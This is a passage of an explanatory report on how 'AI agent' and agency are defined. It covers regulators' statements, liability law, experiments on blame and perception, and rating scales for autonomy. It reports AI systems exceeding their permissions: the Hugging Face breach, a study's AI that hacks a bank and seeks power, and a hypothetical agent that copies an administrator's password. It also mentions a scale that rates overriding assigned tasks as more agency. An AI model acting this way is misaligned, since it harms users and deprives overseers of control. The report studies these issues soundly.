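By the autumn the regulators were focusing less on this distinction and more on particular products. On 30 October the DRCF's members published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), about personal AI agents, which act for individual users. The statement warns that agents may "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). It also says that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

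This settles the matter when a shop uses an agent to answer customers. It is less clear who deployed the woman's agent, because the technology company offers it but she sets it to work. The regulators ask businesses to consider who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right, which suggests the regulators have not decided the question for every case.

The FCA's guidance followed on 24 November, the same week Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK. According to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026), Muse can renew car insurance and make online purchases, but the British version initially can't read bank statements or give personalised financial guidance. The FCA did not name any company. It said a business can't avoid financial regulation by calling itself a technology provider.

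Whether the FCA regulates an agent depends on what the agent does. The Paypers lists activities that may need the regulator's authorisation, including payment services, credit broking and financial advice. If the shopping agent only chose a printer, its maker might need no authorisation, depending on how the payment worked. If it also arranged a loan to pay for the printer, the maker might need authorisation as a credit broker, even if the woman approved every step. Under this test, an agent with low autonomy can be regulated while a highly autonomous one may not be.

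The FCA does expect regulated firms that use AI systems to understand "the degree of autonomy those systems have", along with the risks and the controls needed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. It also wants firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs, so the woman's bank might reasonably have stopped the purchase.

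Regulators can also approach agents through data protection law. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) writes for the ICO that many chatbots mainly respond to prompts, whereas an agent can act autonomously on someone's behalf, which may involve other people's personal information. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027. Until then, an agent that reads the woman's contacts to find a friend who owns a similar printer is subject to the same data protection law as any other software.

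Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit both an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, treating these as separate controls. It also recommends that people remain accountable, with human approval required at set points. The shop or technology company could follow this advice by letting the agent compare printers freely but requiring it to ask the woman before paying.

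In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) lists it with Singapore's framework as an example of rules written specifically for agents. The initiative covers security, common technical standards, and ways to identify an agent and check what it may do. These would help a shop confirm that the woman had authorised her agent to spend 150 dollars, but NIST doesn't decide who pays if the agent spends more.

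### Autonomous weapons

The best-known legal definition of autonomy in weapons comes from the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and could override it. Like SAE's levels for cars, this definition concerns what a person still has to do.

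A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile is usually semi-autonomous, because a pilot chooses an aircraft and the missile follows it. The missile is still clearly goal-directed, since it keeps changing course as the aircraft dodges. A fixed gun that fires at anything approaching faster than a set speed is autonomous, because it selects and engages targets once someone has switched it on, but it is only about as goal-directed as a thermostat. A weapon can therefore meet the definition of autonomous with very little goal-directedness and no learning or planning.

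This makes sense because a commander needs to know whether a person will decide who is shot, and a simple machine that decides badly is as dangerous as a clever one. The directive does not apply this principle consistently, however, since it excludes mines, which explode without an operator choosing the victim. It requires that commanders and operators be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves them considerable discretion.

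The table applies the main definitions to the woman's printer. The entries are judgments, not rulings.

| Text | Does it cover the shopping agent? | Who answers for the printer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as an AI system | The Act does not settle this |
| Law of agency | No, since a program is not a person | Whoever used the program as a tool |
| UETA and E-SIGN | Yes, as an electronic agent | Probably the woman, under her contract with the shop |
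| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Only by analogy | The shop, if its own chatbot misled her |
| UK regulators' texts | Yes, as a personal AI agent | Each business for its own legal duties; the cost is open |
| Singapore's framework | Yes | People, but the framework is voluntary |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, since it is not a weapon | The directive has no bearing on this |

### Do rules need a definition of agency?

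The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, thinks vague definitions are already a problem for governments. For *Lost in Definition*, it compared how leading firms define AI agents and found that autonomy was the only feature they all required, but that they disagreed about what counts as autonomous. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey suggests that someone who has asked a chatbot for a sonnet already knows "a rudimentary version of AI agents".

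CSIS expects this to cause harm in three ways. If a defence agency asks for "agentic capabilities" without saying what it needs, suppliers can meet the requirement with either a relabelled chatbot or a system with more autonomy than the buyer realises. Testers can't design a standard test for a category that includes both a simple script and a fully autonomous system. And officials may not know which legal review applies, or may test the model carefully while missing how it changes who makes decisions.

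CSIS illustrates these dangers with hypothetical cases, so it is hard to say how often they occur. Gartner has complained that suppliers were relabelling conventional automation as agentic, which gives the first one some support. CSIS wants the US government to require suppliers to state where in a decision process a system operates, what it can start without approval, and who is responsible when it acts.

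Companies that spoke to the DRCF took what looks like the opposite view. According to the forum's April 2026 summary, *Key Takeaways from the DRCF Thematic Innovation Hub first series*, they said regulation should not depend on whether a system is labelled agentic or not. They wanted regulators to look instead at what a system does and how much autonomy it has, and to set duties that fit the risk in that setting. Companies selling agents have an interest in avoiding a label that would bring extra duties, but their argument is good. The woman has the same unusable printer whether her program is an agent, a recommender system or a badly written script, and consumer law can apply to all three.

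The two sides are closer than they seem, since neither CSIS's questions nor the other proposal requires anyone to decide whether a system is an agent. Both do need a usable definition of autonomy. For contracts, Mayer Brown defines it as the degree to which a company allows an agent to start or complete actions, and notes that one agent can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. The shopping agent might be free to compare prices, need approval to spend more than 100 dollars, and not be allowed to accept a loan.

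Some rules need a definition of an agent. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents. The agents would have to act in their users' interests, as fiduciaries do. This would borrow the duty of loyalty from the law of agency without making programs legal persons. A company can't know whether to register its product until someone specifies what counts as an agent. A product that recommends printers but leaves the purchase to the user would be a borderline case.

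Hacking law raises a harder problem because it depends on intent. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer without permission. OpenAI didn't intend to break into Hugging Face, and the agents that did so are not persons. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee in autumn 2026 that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but that hacking laws are poorly equipped to hold anyone liable for them, as Zweifel-Keegan reports.

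On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, under which people who build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. Its supporters will have to decide how careless a company must be before it is criminally liable for its agent's hacking. A court could judge that carelessness by what the company's staff knew and should have done, without deciding whether the agent intended anything.

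## Does calling a system an agent change how people judge it?

Voters and jurors will also judge what AI agents do, and few will have read a definition of "agent". If the word makes a system seem more dangerous or blameworthy than another name would, it may affect what people fear and whom they hold responsible. Several experiments come close to testing this. Most change what a system does in a story, and one changes only the wording.

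### An assistant that turns itself on

In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with a total of 2,702 American adults. Participants read a list of facts about one version of Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations and searches for information, and then answered questions. The autonomous version could turn itself on at any time, and when a cool breeze blew through the room, it dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat. The sentient version could sense and feel, and it enjoyed the breeze. Other versions had both abilities or neither. Autonomy here means more than in the working definition, because the autonomous Corion also picks its own goals.

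In the first experiment, people who read about the autonomous Corion rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 for those who read that it had none. They also rated its sentience about 30 points higher, although they had not read that it could feel. In the second experiment, reading that Corion was sentient raised its autonomy rating by about 37 points. These effects shrank but did not disappear in the last two experiments, where everyone was told whether Corion had each ability. Many readers seem to assume that an autonomous machine is also sentient, and that a sentient one is autonomous, unless someone separates the two ideas.

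The researchers also asked whether AI in general might harm people, including future generations. The autonomous version of Corion raised agreement that it might in all three experiments that varied autonomy, by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first. The sentient version did so in only one of three. Autonomy was therefore the more reliable source of alarm, but its effect was small, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation in answers in the largest experiment, which had 1,451 people. Autonomy never changed support for banning advanced AI. Sentience raised that support in one experiment, lowered it in the next and had no effect in the last.

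On average, however, sentience had larger effects than autonomy, including on how strongly people believed that Corion had a mind and that AI systems deserve moral consideration.

In their fourth experiment, Pauketat and colleagues removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" but kept the facts. The autonomous Corion still made AI seem more harmful, so the label probably did not cause most of the effect. This is weak evidence, though, because the versions with and without the labels were tested in separate experiments, at different times and with different people, rather than by assigning participants to one or the other at random.

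### Who decided to rob the bank?

Autonomy also affects whom people hold responsible. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after a conversation with a user, Henry Brown. For one study they wrote three versions, labelled low, medium and high in "agency", that differ in who sets the goal and who chooses the means. Participants rated how far Brown and the AI had each caused the losses, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

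| Version | Who chose the goal | Who chose to hack | Rating for the AI | Rating for Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Brown | Brown | 62.2 | 82.0 |
| Medium | Brown | The AI | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| High | The AI | The AI | 78.1 | 48.0 |

The main change comes between the low and medium versions. When the AI chose the crime, its rating rose by 17 points and Brown's fell by 31. But Brown also behaves differently in the two stories. In the low version he is "a malicious user" who orders the break-in, while in the medium version he only asks the AI to make money quickly. Some of the drop in his rating must come from his more innocent behavior.

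The high version has a similar problem. Brown mentions that he needs money for a political campaign, and the AI infers that money would increase its own influence, which it has come to value. Because the AI starts setting its own goals and seeking power in the same story, the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. Ratings for the medium and high versions did not differ significantly. Once the AI had picked the crime, readers seem to have cared little about whether it also wanted power. But only about 50 people read each version, and a study that small could easily miss a modest difference.

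Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI asked Brown to make money quickly and he decided to rob the bank, participants rated him at about 93 and the AI at 27. In the earlier version, where Brown made the same vague request and the AI decided to rob the bank, the AI got about 80 and Brown got 51. Participants held the AI responsible for its choice, but less so than a human who made the same choice.

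### The same articles in different words

Hou, Hao and colleagues tested wording more directly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each, with the same content. For example, one version of a passage states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other states that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers, among other topics.

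The researchers used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit the hypotheses that the wording matters and that it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, Bayes factors can provide evidence that there is no effect. With the data for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for one.

Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophes from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was strong, so a single session can change opinions. But the warnings did not clearly change how likely people thought humans were to lose control, and they had little or no effect on how much responsibility people assigned to users or developers. The analysis included 815 people in total.

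The experiments on whether descriptions of AI affect people's opinions tested different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Pauketat and colleagues, like Carro and Lagnado, changed what the system could do or had done, while Hou and colleagues changed only the words for the same facts. Readers who become more wary of a machine that picks its own goals may be reasoning well, because they have new information about the machine, which a change of wording alone would not give them.

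The experiments also measured different things. Descriptions of Corion greatly changed people's views of Corion but only slightly changed their views of AI in general, which is mainly what Hou and colleagues asked about. An effect as small as the one these descriptions had on fear of AI would be hard to detect in Hou and colleagues' study too.

None of these studies varied the word "agent" by itself. It might influence readers more than the articles' wording did, because people use it to convey facts. Someone who knows only that a product is an "AI agent" may assume that it acts without asking, much as Corion's readers assumed that an autonomous assistant could feel. The articles ran to seven or eight pages and left readers little to guess, whereas a headline or product page gives much less information. Companies also choose the word partly for what it suggests.

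Carro and Lagnado's last study comes closest to testing whether the word "agentic" affects people's judgments. It divided the AI into a language model that planned the break-in and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, participants rated the tool significantly higher than the model (78 versus 69). However, the tool also made the transfers, and people tend to see whoever performs the final act as the main cause. Isolating the effect of the label would require calling the same component "agentic" for some participants and not for others.

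These studies also don't show what years of exposure would do. Hou and colleagues say that small effects could build up as people meet the same language repeatedly. All four research teams recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and recorded only what they said, so someone who rated Corion as a threat might still let an agent book a holiday for them.

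### Jurors who blame the software

The fourth team, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), studied fault, which determines who pays. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four imaginary cases. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data, and in another, someone used AI to fake a kidnapping. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

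Of the jurors who understood the cases, 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They saw the same software in different ways. In the data case, one juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the files without checking with anyone. The juror saw no need to blame the company separately. Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it to.

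The second round shows how jurors reassign this blame when they can't assign any to the AI. Suppose a juror first gives the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If she thinks the company should answer for its software, she will raise its share to 55% and leave the others unchanged. If she instead scales up the three remaining shares proportionally, she will give the victim about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. The company then takes on less than half of the AI's share, and the victim receives less compensation because each point of fault reduces it.

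In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the fault went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Only 27% gave the victim or the user more fault than they would have received if the AI's share had been divided in proportion to the other parties' existing shares. Which figure is more appropriate depends on whether the company should answer for everything its AI does, and the jurors' answers can't settle that.

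Jurors who thought of AI as able to plan and control itself were barely more likely to blame it. The correlation was 0.12, and the data are compatible with no relationship. But Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors about the AI systems they use in daily life. A juror might think her own chatbot has no agency and still believe the program in the story acted by itself.

### Does the label protect companies?

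Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that companies may benefit from such blame. In their view, people grant agency to one another, and sometimes to machines, when they treat them as answerable for what they do. Agency isn't a property inside a system that comes in larger or smaller amounts. A toddler and an adult may knock over the same vase, but we expect only the adult to explain himself and pay for it. They therefore think that talk of "increasing agency" in AI models makes no sense unless it means that people are treating the models differently.

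They conclude from this that if a company convinces the public that its model is an agent, some of the blame for a failure may move from the company to the model. They also warn of "agency washing", in which companies would use legal personhood for AI agents to avoid liability, though they think lawmakers are unlikely to grant such personhood soon. Gartner's "agent washing" is a different complaint, about relabelled products.

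Timaite and Castelle base the argument on a close reading of how AI researchers have defined agents since the 1990s and on work in sociology and anthropology, but present no data on the public. They suggest that blaming one of today's AI agents might seem strange, since it can't learn from the experience. Many of the jurors did so anyway, and participants in the bank study who read the medium version rated the AI's blame at 74 out of 100. These results support the first step of the argument, that people will blame a machine.

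The second step, that the company then gets less blame, has much weaker support. Carro and Lagnado wrote versions of the bank story that included the AI's developer. When the AI chose the crime, participants gave the developer about 82 for causing the losses, the AI 73 and Brown 38. When Brown ordered the crime, they still gave the developer 78. Participants held the developer responsible even when they held a highly autonomous AI responsible too. This may be partly because the developer was careless in both versions, releasing the system despite a worrying test in one and skipping proper tests in the other. They might have blamed a developer less if it had taken every precaution.

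Brown benefited from the developer's presence in the story. His rating fell from 51 to 38, even though the new version had him leave the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping. The AI's rating hardly changed. This suggests that people divide responsibility among whichever humans the story mentions. A company might therefore gain more from a news report that doesn't mention it than from one that calls its product an agent.

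How researchers ask about blame also matters. On Carro and Lagnado's separate scales, a participant can blame the AI heavily without blaming the developer any less. The jurors' percentages had to add up to 100, so any fault they assigned to the AI came out of someone else's share. A court that divides damages works more like the juror study, except that the AI isn't one of the parties.

Hou and colleagues' results are also some evidence against the idea that wording protects companies. In the plainer articles on recommendation systems, companies "use" algorithms to predict what people will buy, while in the human-like versions the systems make the predictions. This difference did not affect how readers ranked developers for responsibility in other cases, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours.

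Timaite and Castelle could still be right about the word "agent", or about the effect of hearing it for years. Researchers could test the word's effect by giving two groups the same account of a company whose system deletes its customers' records, calling the system an "AI agent" for one group and a "program" for the other, and comparing how much of the fault each group assigns to the company.

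## Would several separate ratings serve better than the word "agent"?

A buyer learns little about a product from the word "agent", so several researchers would prefer separate ratings for what a system does without asking, what it can change and how hard a task it can manage. Dung's five dimensions are one version of this idea, and others have designed scales for regulators and engineers.

### Four scales for regulators

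Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality (the range of tasks it can do).

| Grade | Autonomy | Efficacy (examples) | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task alone | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
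| 2 | Does several tasks while a person stays ready to take over | Small effects by way of people | One goal that takes a complex series of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks but needs a person for critical decisions | Substantial effects by way of people | Splits a goal into subgoals | Several different kinds of task |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Substantial physical effects | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most human cognitive tasks |
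| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Near-total control of a physical environment | Generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

The efficacy grade depends on how much the system can change its environment (a little, substantially or comprehensively) and on whether that environment is a simulation, the real world through people, or the physical world directly. If we number each set of options from 1 to 3, the grade is the sum of the two numbers minus 1.

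They then rate four systems, including Waymo's driverless car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

No system comes first on every scale. The Waymo car has the highest grades for autonomy and efficacy, but a lower one for generality than ChatGPT-3.5, which few people would call an agent. The grades add up to 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude and 14 for Waymo, but these totals would hide differences a regulator needs to know about, such as that a Waymo car can run someone over while ChatGPT-3.5 can give bad advice on almost any subject.

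Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore link each scale to a different precaution. Autonomy affects how closely people should supervise a system, and efficacy affects how strict its safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the system is doing what people want. We can compare a program's summary of a document with a person's, but a plan that trades off many aims over a year is much harder to judge. Generality helps show whether rules for one industry are enough.

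Claude's grades are one higher than ChatGPT-3.5's on every scale except generality. Tools and better reasoning probably explain much of the difference, but the two products also use different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools.

### Bent's test for the word

In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) proposes keeping the word but restricting its meaning. She describes two papers from the same conference. In one, the "agents" are language models that make medical decisions together in a hierarchy, and in the other, they are programs that learn games such as hide and seek through reinforcement learning. We would learn little about one kind from a test designed for the other. She also worries that policymakers will adopt poor definitions because researchers haven't agreed on a better one.

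She would call a system an agent only if it meets three requirements:

- It has a lasting and measurable effect on its environment.
- It pursues goals through several steps of planning and adapts to circumstances.
- It keeps track of the state of its environment, and this record persists between interactions.

Basic chatbots and image classifiers fail this test, so ChatGPT-3.5 would probably not count as an agent. A coding agent passes the first two requirements, but whether it passes the third depends on what counts as an interaction. It passes if each tool call is an interaction, because the earlier steps stay in its context, but it may fail if an interaction is a whole session. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) gave Claude Code 1 out of 5 for persistence during use, the grade for a system that keeps its context only within a single session.

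Bent then rates the systems that qualify at one of three levels (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on five dimensions. Her examples of the lowest and highest levels are:

- *Environmental interaction*: a factory arm that picks up known parts from known places; a household robot that chooses the right utensils for a recipe.
- *Goal-directed behaviour*: a stock-control program that rearranges part of a warehouse; a teaching system that sets and revises objectives for each student.
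- *Temporal coherence*, or consistency over time: a smart home that remembers recent settings; a research system that recalls experiments that failed months ago.
- *Learning and adaptation*: a document sorter that improves only when engineers retrain it; a traffic system that applies what it learns in one district to another.
- *Autonomy*: a trading program that stops when its data look wrong; a factory controller that works out a response to a new combination of breakdowns.

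She rates an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner at the threshold level for interaction and goals and at the intermediate level for temporal coherence and autonomy. The vacuum rates lowest on learning because it can't improve with experience.

Bent uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system shows these features. She avoids "agency" because in philosophy and sociology it means the capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully within a social or moral framework, and she makes no claim about that. She presents "agenticness" as a new term, although Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI had used it in 2023. The term avoids confusion with that meaning of "agency" but still sounds like a single quantity, so a buyer who hears that a product has "high agenticness" has to ask which dimension is high.

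### What the lists leave out

Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, searched for research on governing agentic AI, narrowed more than 3,000 papers to 21 peer-reviewed works, and listed eight attributes that these works give to agentic AI. The table compares their list with the two sets of scales.

| Attribute | Works out of 21 | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
|---|---|---|---|
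| Goal complexity | 16 | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptability | 14 | No | Yes, with learning |
| Environmental interaction | 14 | Yes, as efficacy | Yes |
| Learning | 13 | No | Yes |
| Making workflows efficient | 9 | No | No |
| Working with other agents | 9 | No | No |
| Temporal coherence | 1 | No | Yes |
| Generality | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Power-seeking | Not listed | No | No |
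| Misalignment | Not listed | No | No |

The counts are approximate because Raji and Bashir sometimes inferred an attribute that a paper didn't state. For example, only Bent's paper uses the term "temporal coherence", but others discuss memory.

Dung's dimensions, Feng and colleagues' levels and Chan and colleagues' four features don't rate power-seeking or misalignment either. Dung asks which of his dimensions would help a system take power, but none of them measures whether it tries to. Presgraves comes closer. His highest grade for forming goals, which he gave to no system, is for one that "overrides assigned tasks that conflict with" its own purpose, so disobedience can count as more agency on his scale.

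*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to measure Bent's five dimensions, includes several safety measures under autonomy. One calculates risk as the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity of the violations (0.25 for minor, 0.5 for medium and 1 for severe). Suppose one agent breaks a minor rule in four tasks out of 100 by writing to the wrong folder, and another breaks a severe rule in one task out of 100 by copying an administrator's password for later use. Both get a risk score of 0.01, although only the second has done anything that looks like seeking power.

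These scales reasonably leave out misalignment, because they mostly describe what a system can do, and misalignment concerns what it pursues. A profile therefore can't show how likely a system is to do harm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their efficacy grades represent increasing potential impact "and hence associated risk", but that is true only if we hold the system's goals and its users' intentions fixed.

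### One coding agent, two profiles

Suppose a software company uses the same coding agent in two ways. During the day, a programmer approves each command, and the agent edits a copy of the code without access to the internet or the company's live systems. At night, it works alone on the live website, with access to the internet and stored passwords. The grades below are rough judgments on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales.

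| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 4 |
| Efficacy | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Reach | A copy of the code | The live website, customers' records, the internet, and any system the passwords open |
| Evidence of misalignment | Similar agents have broken explicit limits in tests; the rate in ordinary use is uncertain | The same |
| Likely damage from one bad run | Wasted time | Lost or leaked customer data |

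The night agent's efficacy is hard to grade because its environment, a live website, doesn't fit any category on the scale. The website is neither a simulation nor a physical object, and the agent changes it without going through a person.

The night agent's reach is more worrying than a Waymo car's, although the two look alike on the four scales apart from the agent's wider range of skills. Their similar ratings might suggest similar precautions, such as constant monitoring and a way to take over. But the car affects only the people and things near it on the road, while the agent could send every customer's record to a stranger before anyone intervened, and nobody could undo this. It could also find a password to another system, so its reach might grow during the job. These risks would remain even if the agent always tried to do what it was told, because it could make a mistake or believe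 a forged email.

The evidence about misalignment makes the night arrangement look worse still. The Hugging Face breach showed that agents may knowingly exceed their permission, but the company can't infer from it how often its own agent would do so with a product's usual instructions and harness. Suppose the agent exceeds its permission in one run out of 1,000. The company can then expect this about once in three years if it starts one run a night, and about every second night if it starts 500.

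The company could keep the night shift and remove the passwords. This would leave the grades for autonomy, goal complexity and generality unchanged, but it would prevent much of the possible damage. The company should also check that the day agent is isolated, since OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents too.

### Would two people give the same grades?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that choosing and validating measures for their scales remains a significant task, and their own ratings show why. They give AlphaGo a 1 for efficacy because it can affect only the outcome of a game and can't change the rules, but they also write that it shows complete mastery of Go. A rater who took that mastery as comprehensive control of a simulation would give it a 3, the same as Claude.

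Presgraves acknowledges a similar problem. He rated six systems by himself, and his own companion program, Airi, scored highest. He rates what a system does between tasks separately, and gives a 4 only if it would still act without any prompts, schedules or outside events. Airi has an internal clock, which he treats as a source of computing time, not a schedule. He accepts that someone who disagreed would give Airi at most 2 on the dimensions that depend on this choice.

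Evaluators of agentic AI often don't check whether raters agree. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers and found that 26 reported no chance-adjusted measure of agreement between raters. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), three reviewers judged the validity of studies by fixed criteria, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If they would have agreed 40% of the time by chance, they actually agreed about 54% of the time. They were judging studies, but grading agents by written criteria is a similar task.

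Separate ratings can also influence one another. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) warns of a halo effect, in which a rater who likes one thing about a product rates everything else about it more highly. If raters give a famous coding agent a 4 on all four scales for this reason, the ratings are no more informative than the word "agent".

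### What exactly would the profile describe?

Even reliable grades would soon go out of date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that a new tool, a better memory or a different deployment can change a system's profile, and they ask when one agent becomes a different agent. They suggest reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. An employee can connect a coding agent to a new database in a minute, so regular reassessment may suit a car better than a coding agent. Companies could instead grade goal complexity and generality whenever the model changes, and have the harness log every change to the agent's permissions and approval settings.

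Timaite and Castelle raise a deeper objection. If agency is something people grant by holding one another answerable, we can't grade how much of it the coding agent has by inspecting the system. This is a good reason not to call the sum of the grades "agency", but it is a weaker objection to the separate scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel already define autonomy by how much the system depends on a principal, so their autonomy grade describes a relationship.

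Their scales do not measure whose interests the system serves. Bent quotes an advocacy group's term for this, "agentiality", meaning how far a system is "actually authorized to ably represent the end user". Two shopping agents could have identical grades on all four scales even if one secretly favoured shops that paid its maker a commission.

### Proposals for a shared vocabulary

Bent asks researchers and test designers to state which dimensions they are studying and at what level, though she doesn't expect to impose her terms on anyone. Lassiter and Bent have since started an online collection, the Agent Compendium, that matches each dimension to existing tests.

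Their survey also shows that similar words can mislead. On a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, level 2 is "AI as a consultant" and level 3 is "AI as a collaborator". On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A report that an agent works "at consultant level" could mean that it gives advice when asked, or that it does most of the work and asks its user for advice.

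Philosophers and AI researchers discussed the problem at a May 2026 symposium organised by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that one panel asked what shared vocabulary could stop people from reading human qualities into machines. The computer scientist Audrey Durand had no simple solution. She said researchers have long spoken of "training" a model without implying that it learns as people do, but words such as "wanting" and "deciding" cause more confusion now that systems behave more like people. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi denied that current language models are agents in any meaningful sense, and thought the more immediate danger was that people would treat them as if they were.

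Other speakers proposed dividing the concept. The philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal agency, which needs only adaptive, goal-directed interaction with an environment, from intentional agency, which adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency, which adds reflection on them. A system with only minimal agency could score high on all of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades. Dominic Martin, who works on business ethics, advised starting from a practical question, such as who is responsible for a decision, instead of asking whether a system is really conscious.

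The participants did not agree on a vocabulary, and the organisers had not expected them to settle what artificial agency is. Tegan Maharaj, one of Chan's co-authors, suggested that researchers say what they mean by "agency" each time they use the word, and how they would measure it. An engineer could then write that a coding agent has "agency, meaning that it plans a day's work and changes live systems directly", and Hattiangadi could accept that sentence while still denying that the program wants anything.
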